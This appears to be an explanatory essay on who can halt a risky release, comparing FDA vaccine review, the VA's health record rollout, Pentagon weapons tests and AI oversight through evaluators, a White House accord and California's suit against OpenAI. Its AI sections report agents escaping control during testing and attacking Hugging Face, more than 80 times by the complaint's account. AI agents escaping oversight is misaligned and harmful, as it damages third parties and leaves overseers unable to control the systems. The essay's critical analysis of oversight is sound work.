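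This made a release before the election practically impossible. Pfizer began its main trial in late July and gave the two doses three weeks apart, so even the first volunteers would not be two months past their second dose until mid-October. White House officials held up the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA included the condition in its papers for a public meeting of outside advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, and Trump called it "just another political hit job".

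The FDA's legal position explains little of this, because the president appoints its commissioner and can dismiss him. The manufacturers probably mattered more. On 8 September, the chief executives of nine of them pledged to apply only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective by the standards of expert regulators. The FDA needed an application to authorise a vaccine, and the companies had promised not to submit one before then. Because they promised jointly, each also had less reason to fear that a rival would apply first. Peter Marks, the career official in charge of vaccines at the FDA, had also said in August that he would resign if the agency approved an unproven one.

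Company executives also could not act on encouraging early results, because they could not compare the vaccine and placebo groups. A data monitoring board of outside experts made that comparison. The National Institutes of Health, a government research agency, convened a shared board for several government-backed trials, and Pfizer appointed its own. Such a board can only recommend stopping a trial, but a company takes some risk by ignoring it. In March 2021 the shared board complained that AstraZeneca's announced efficacy of 79 percent might rest on outdated data. The government made the complaint public, and within days AstraZeneca issued a figure of 76 percent.

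Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was more than 90 percent effective, and applied on 20 November after reaching the two-month mark. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, a day after its outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour. The Washington Post reported that the White House chief of staff had told the commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise it that day or resign, a threat that by then could affect the timing of the release but not the evidence for it. Hahn disputed the account.

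During the wait, in early December, more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19. Critics such as the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that the FDA gave too little weight to deaths caused by delay. Britain had authorised the same vaccine on 2 December. The follow-up rule accounts for the 11 days between the first results and the application, and the FDA's review took another 21. The rule may have added more than 11 days, because Pfizer had dropped an earlier planned analysis after talks with the FDA.

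The 11-day delay would have led to about 5,700 deaths if it postponed protection for a million nursing home residents, if 4 in every 1,000 of them would have died of the disease each week without the vaccine, and if the vaccine would have prevented 90 percent of those deaths. The true figure was probably lower, since doses were scarce and many of the first went to health workers.

But an early release might have discouraged people from getting vaccinated. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who would definitely or probably take a vaccine fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, then recovered to 60 percent in November. If a rushed release had put off 1 percent of American adults, about 2.5 million people, and 2 in 1,000 of them had later died as a result, there would have been 5,000 deaths, nearly as many as in the example of delay. Nobody can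 observe how many people got vaccinated because of the rule, so the argument remains unresolved.

### The veterans' health record system

The FDA judged the vaccine before anyone outside a trial received it, whereas the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US veterans, paused its new health record system only after patients had been harmed.

The VA signed a $10 billion contract in 2018 with Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022, and launched the system at its first site in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020. In July 2022 the department's Inspector General reported that the system had sent more than 11,000 orders for care to a queue that clinicians did not know existed, so orders for tests or appointments could go unfilled. The VA's reviewers had linked the fault to 149 cases of patient harm. By the time the report appeared, the department had launched the system at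 four more sites.

In February 2021, GAO recommended that the VA resolve all critical and high-severity test findings before expanding. The VA eventually did so to GAO's satisfaction, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges VA to Implement Remaining EHR Recommendations*. But GAO can only recommend such a condition.

In April 2023 the VA halted most launches of its electronic health record (EHR) system. MeriTalk's *VA Completes 2026 EHR Rollout With Cleveland, Anchorage Deployments* reports that the VA first wanted to improve reliability, productivity and the experience of clinicians and veterans at the existing sites. The exception was a North Chicago hospital it shares with the military, where the system went live in March 2024. These aims were sensible but hard to use as readiness criteria. As late as March 2025, GAO recommended that the VA set baselines and targets for measuring the system's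 effects, which the VA has since done.

The VA could pause because it was launching the system site by site, and the hospitals that had not switched still had their old records. No deadline like HealthCare.gov's opening date forced it to continue. During the pause, the department resolved hundreds of problems, many of which it blamed on sites modifying the system themselves. It also adopted one standard version and replaced several decision-making councils with one that reports to the department's leaders, according to ExecutiveGov's *VA Hits 2026 EHR Goal in Cleveland, Anchorage*.

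Launches resumed in Michigan in April 2026. By 24 October the system had gone live at 13 more hospitals, compared with six sites in the three and a half years to March 2024. Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence said in November that there had been "no critical patient safety issues" in the 2026 launches and that prescriptions now transferred with more than 99.9 percent accuracy, according to MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track*. At that rate, nearly 1,000 of every million prescriptions could still transfer incorrectly.

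GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony to the Senate on 18 November, gives the results some support. VA officials told GAO that the four Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their targets, but a survey of user satisfaction was unfinished, and the VA had not fully implemented 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov, one of these is to reinstate an independent assessment of how the system performs in use. Because that assessment is missing, FedScoop's *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* is probably right that nobody outside the VA and Oracle can say how the rollout is going.

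The VA nevertheless plans 26 launches in 2027. Lawrence leads the rollout and visited each of this year's sites to work through readiness questions. HealthCare.gov had no senior official that close to the problems, but Lawrence has also promised the schedule. In *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026), a former Oracle employee alleges that the company laid her off after she warned supervisors about poor training and unresolved clinical problems. This is one person's claim, and an independent assessment would help check it.

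Outside reviewers such as the VA's Inspector General and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can find faults but cannot stop a launch. The president appoints the Inspector General with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them, as Trump did in January 2025. The head of GAO is better protected from dismissal, because the president appoints them for 15 years and only Congress can remove them.

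### Independent tests of weapons

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. A major weapon may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed an operational test, in which ordinary troops use it in realistic combat conditions. The manufacturer's staff may take part only in the ways they would in a war. The director then reports to the head of the Pentagon and to Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress reasons for dismissing the director.

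However, the law requires only a report, so the director cannot stop the Pentagon from ordering full production of a weapon that did badly. In November 2000 Philip Coyle, then the director, reported that the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, was not operationally suitable. Officials had not yet decided on full production when an Osprey crashed in December and killed four Marines. They then postponed the decision, and approved full production only in 2005, after a redesign and new tests. Coyle's report alone might have delayed the program, but the crash makes it impossible to know.

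The Pentagon can also buy a great deal before the test is complete. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 F-35 fighters by March 2024, when the Pentagon approved the move from low-rate to full-rate production.

It is hard to say how often programs proceed despite a poor report, because some reports are classified and many have mixed findings, for example that a weapon hits its targets but breaks down too often. A commander facing an enemy may reasonably want that weapon anyway. The report at least lets Congress learn what it is paying for.

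Protecting a checker from dismissal does little good if the customer can cut its staff. Hegseth weakened the office in May 2025 without changing the law. He ordered it to shrink from 94 government employees to 46 and to end its contractor support, and said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The office still has a legal duty to judge whether each test was adequate, but it has fewer people to plan tests and examine the data.

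### Who can stop an AI release?

No American agency has to authorise a frontier model before its release, as the FDA does with a vaccine. The checks that exist differ in who controls them:

| Checker | Who appoints it | Who can dismiss it | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator, such as METR | The developer invites it and grants access | The developer can end its access | No |
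| External auditor under the White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer, since the accord has no rule on this | No |
| Board committee under the accord | The company's board | The board | Only if the company gives it that power |
| California's attorney general | The state's voters | The state's voters, or its legislature by impeachment | Only by persuading a judge |

An outside evaluator can still influence a release by publishing what it finds. METR, for example, publicly disputed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. But a developer that dislikes a review can give the evaluator less access next time, and the evaluator knows this when deciding how to word its findings.

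State law has so far done more to require disclosure than to make release decisions independent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by an outside firm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

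OpenAI has a stronger internal check because of its legal structure. When it restructured in 2025, its commitments to California attorney general Rob Bonta included a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. The committee can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Its members are directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, so managers who want a launch cannot simply replace them. It is unclear what role, if any, the committee had in the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Its power over releases could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during a test.

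### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that would give each company some version of these checks. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems. The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they should cover an escape like July's.

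The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether a model is ready for release. A company could have monitors that work as designed and still release a model whose remaining risk most people would reject.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally binding and has no penalties or supervising agency. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, does not require companies to publish audit results, and does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this flexibility, arguing that it lets companies choose a competent auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It adds that a company that breaks a public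 promise might face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. That is possible, but the president appoints the commissioners. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

Officials and the companies set the first dates on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. The auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards exist. That could be useful if they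 help write demanding standards, but a company that hires its auditor and also helps write the standards could make the audit easy by choosing a lenient auditor or by weakening the standards.

These dates are at least public and easy to check. By February, readers should be able to see whether each signatory has named an auditor, and whether that auditor may publish its findings or tell the government about a disagreement. Giving auditors a fixed term, like that of the head of GAO, would also help, because a developer could not then replace one for an unwelcome report.

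### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can order a company to act, which a voluntary accord cannot do, but usually only after the harm has happened. On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

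No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. Similar incidents at other developers would weaken the case for treating OpenAI as unusually careless, but they would not show that the testing was safe.

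Bonta is independent in a way that no auditor hired by OpenAI could be. He answers to California's voters, and neither the company nor the president can dismiss him. He sued OpenAI even though the state has a reason to go easy on AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that AI investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus.

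The suit asks for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents, each as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misleading statement to each customer could produce a far larger sum. The court orders and the surrender of profits are probably the greater threat, because they could make a rushed test cost more than a delayed one.

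A lawsuit can also reveal who knew what. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the attack and that executives pushed for faster testing. Managers who expect a court to read their emails have a reason to take such warnings seriously before a launch, but also to avoid putting them in writing.
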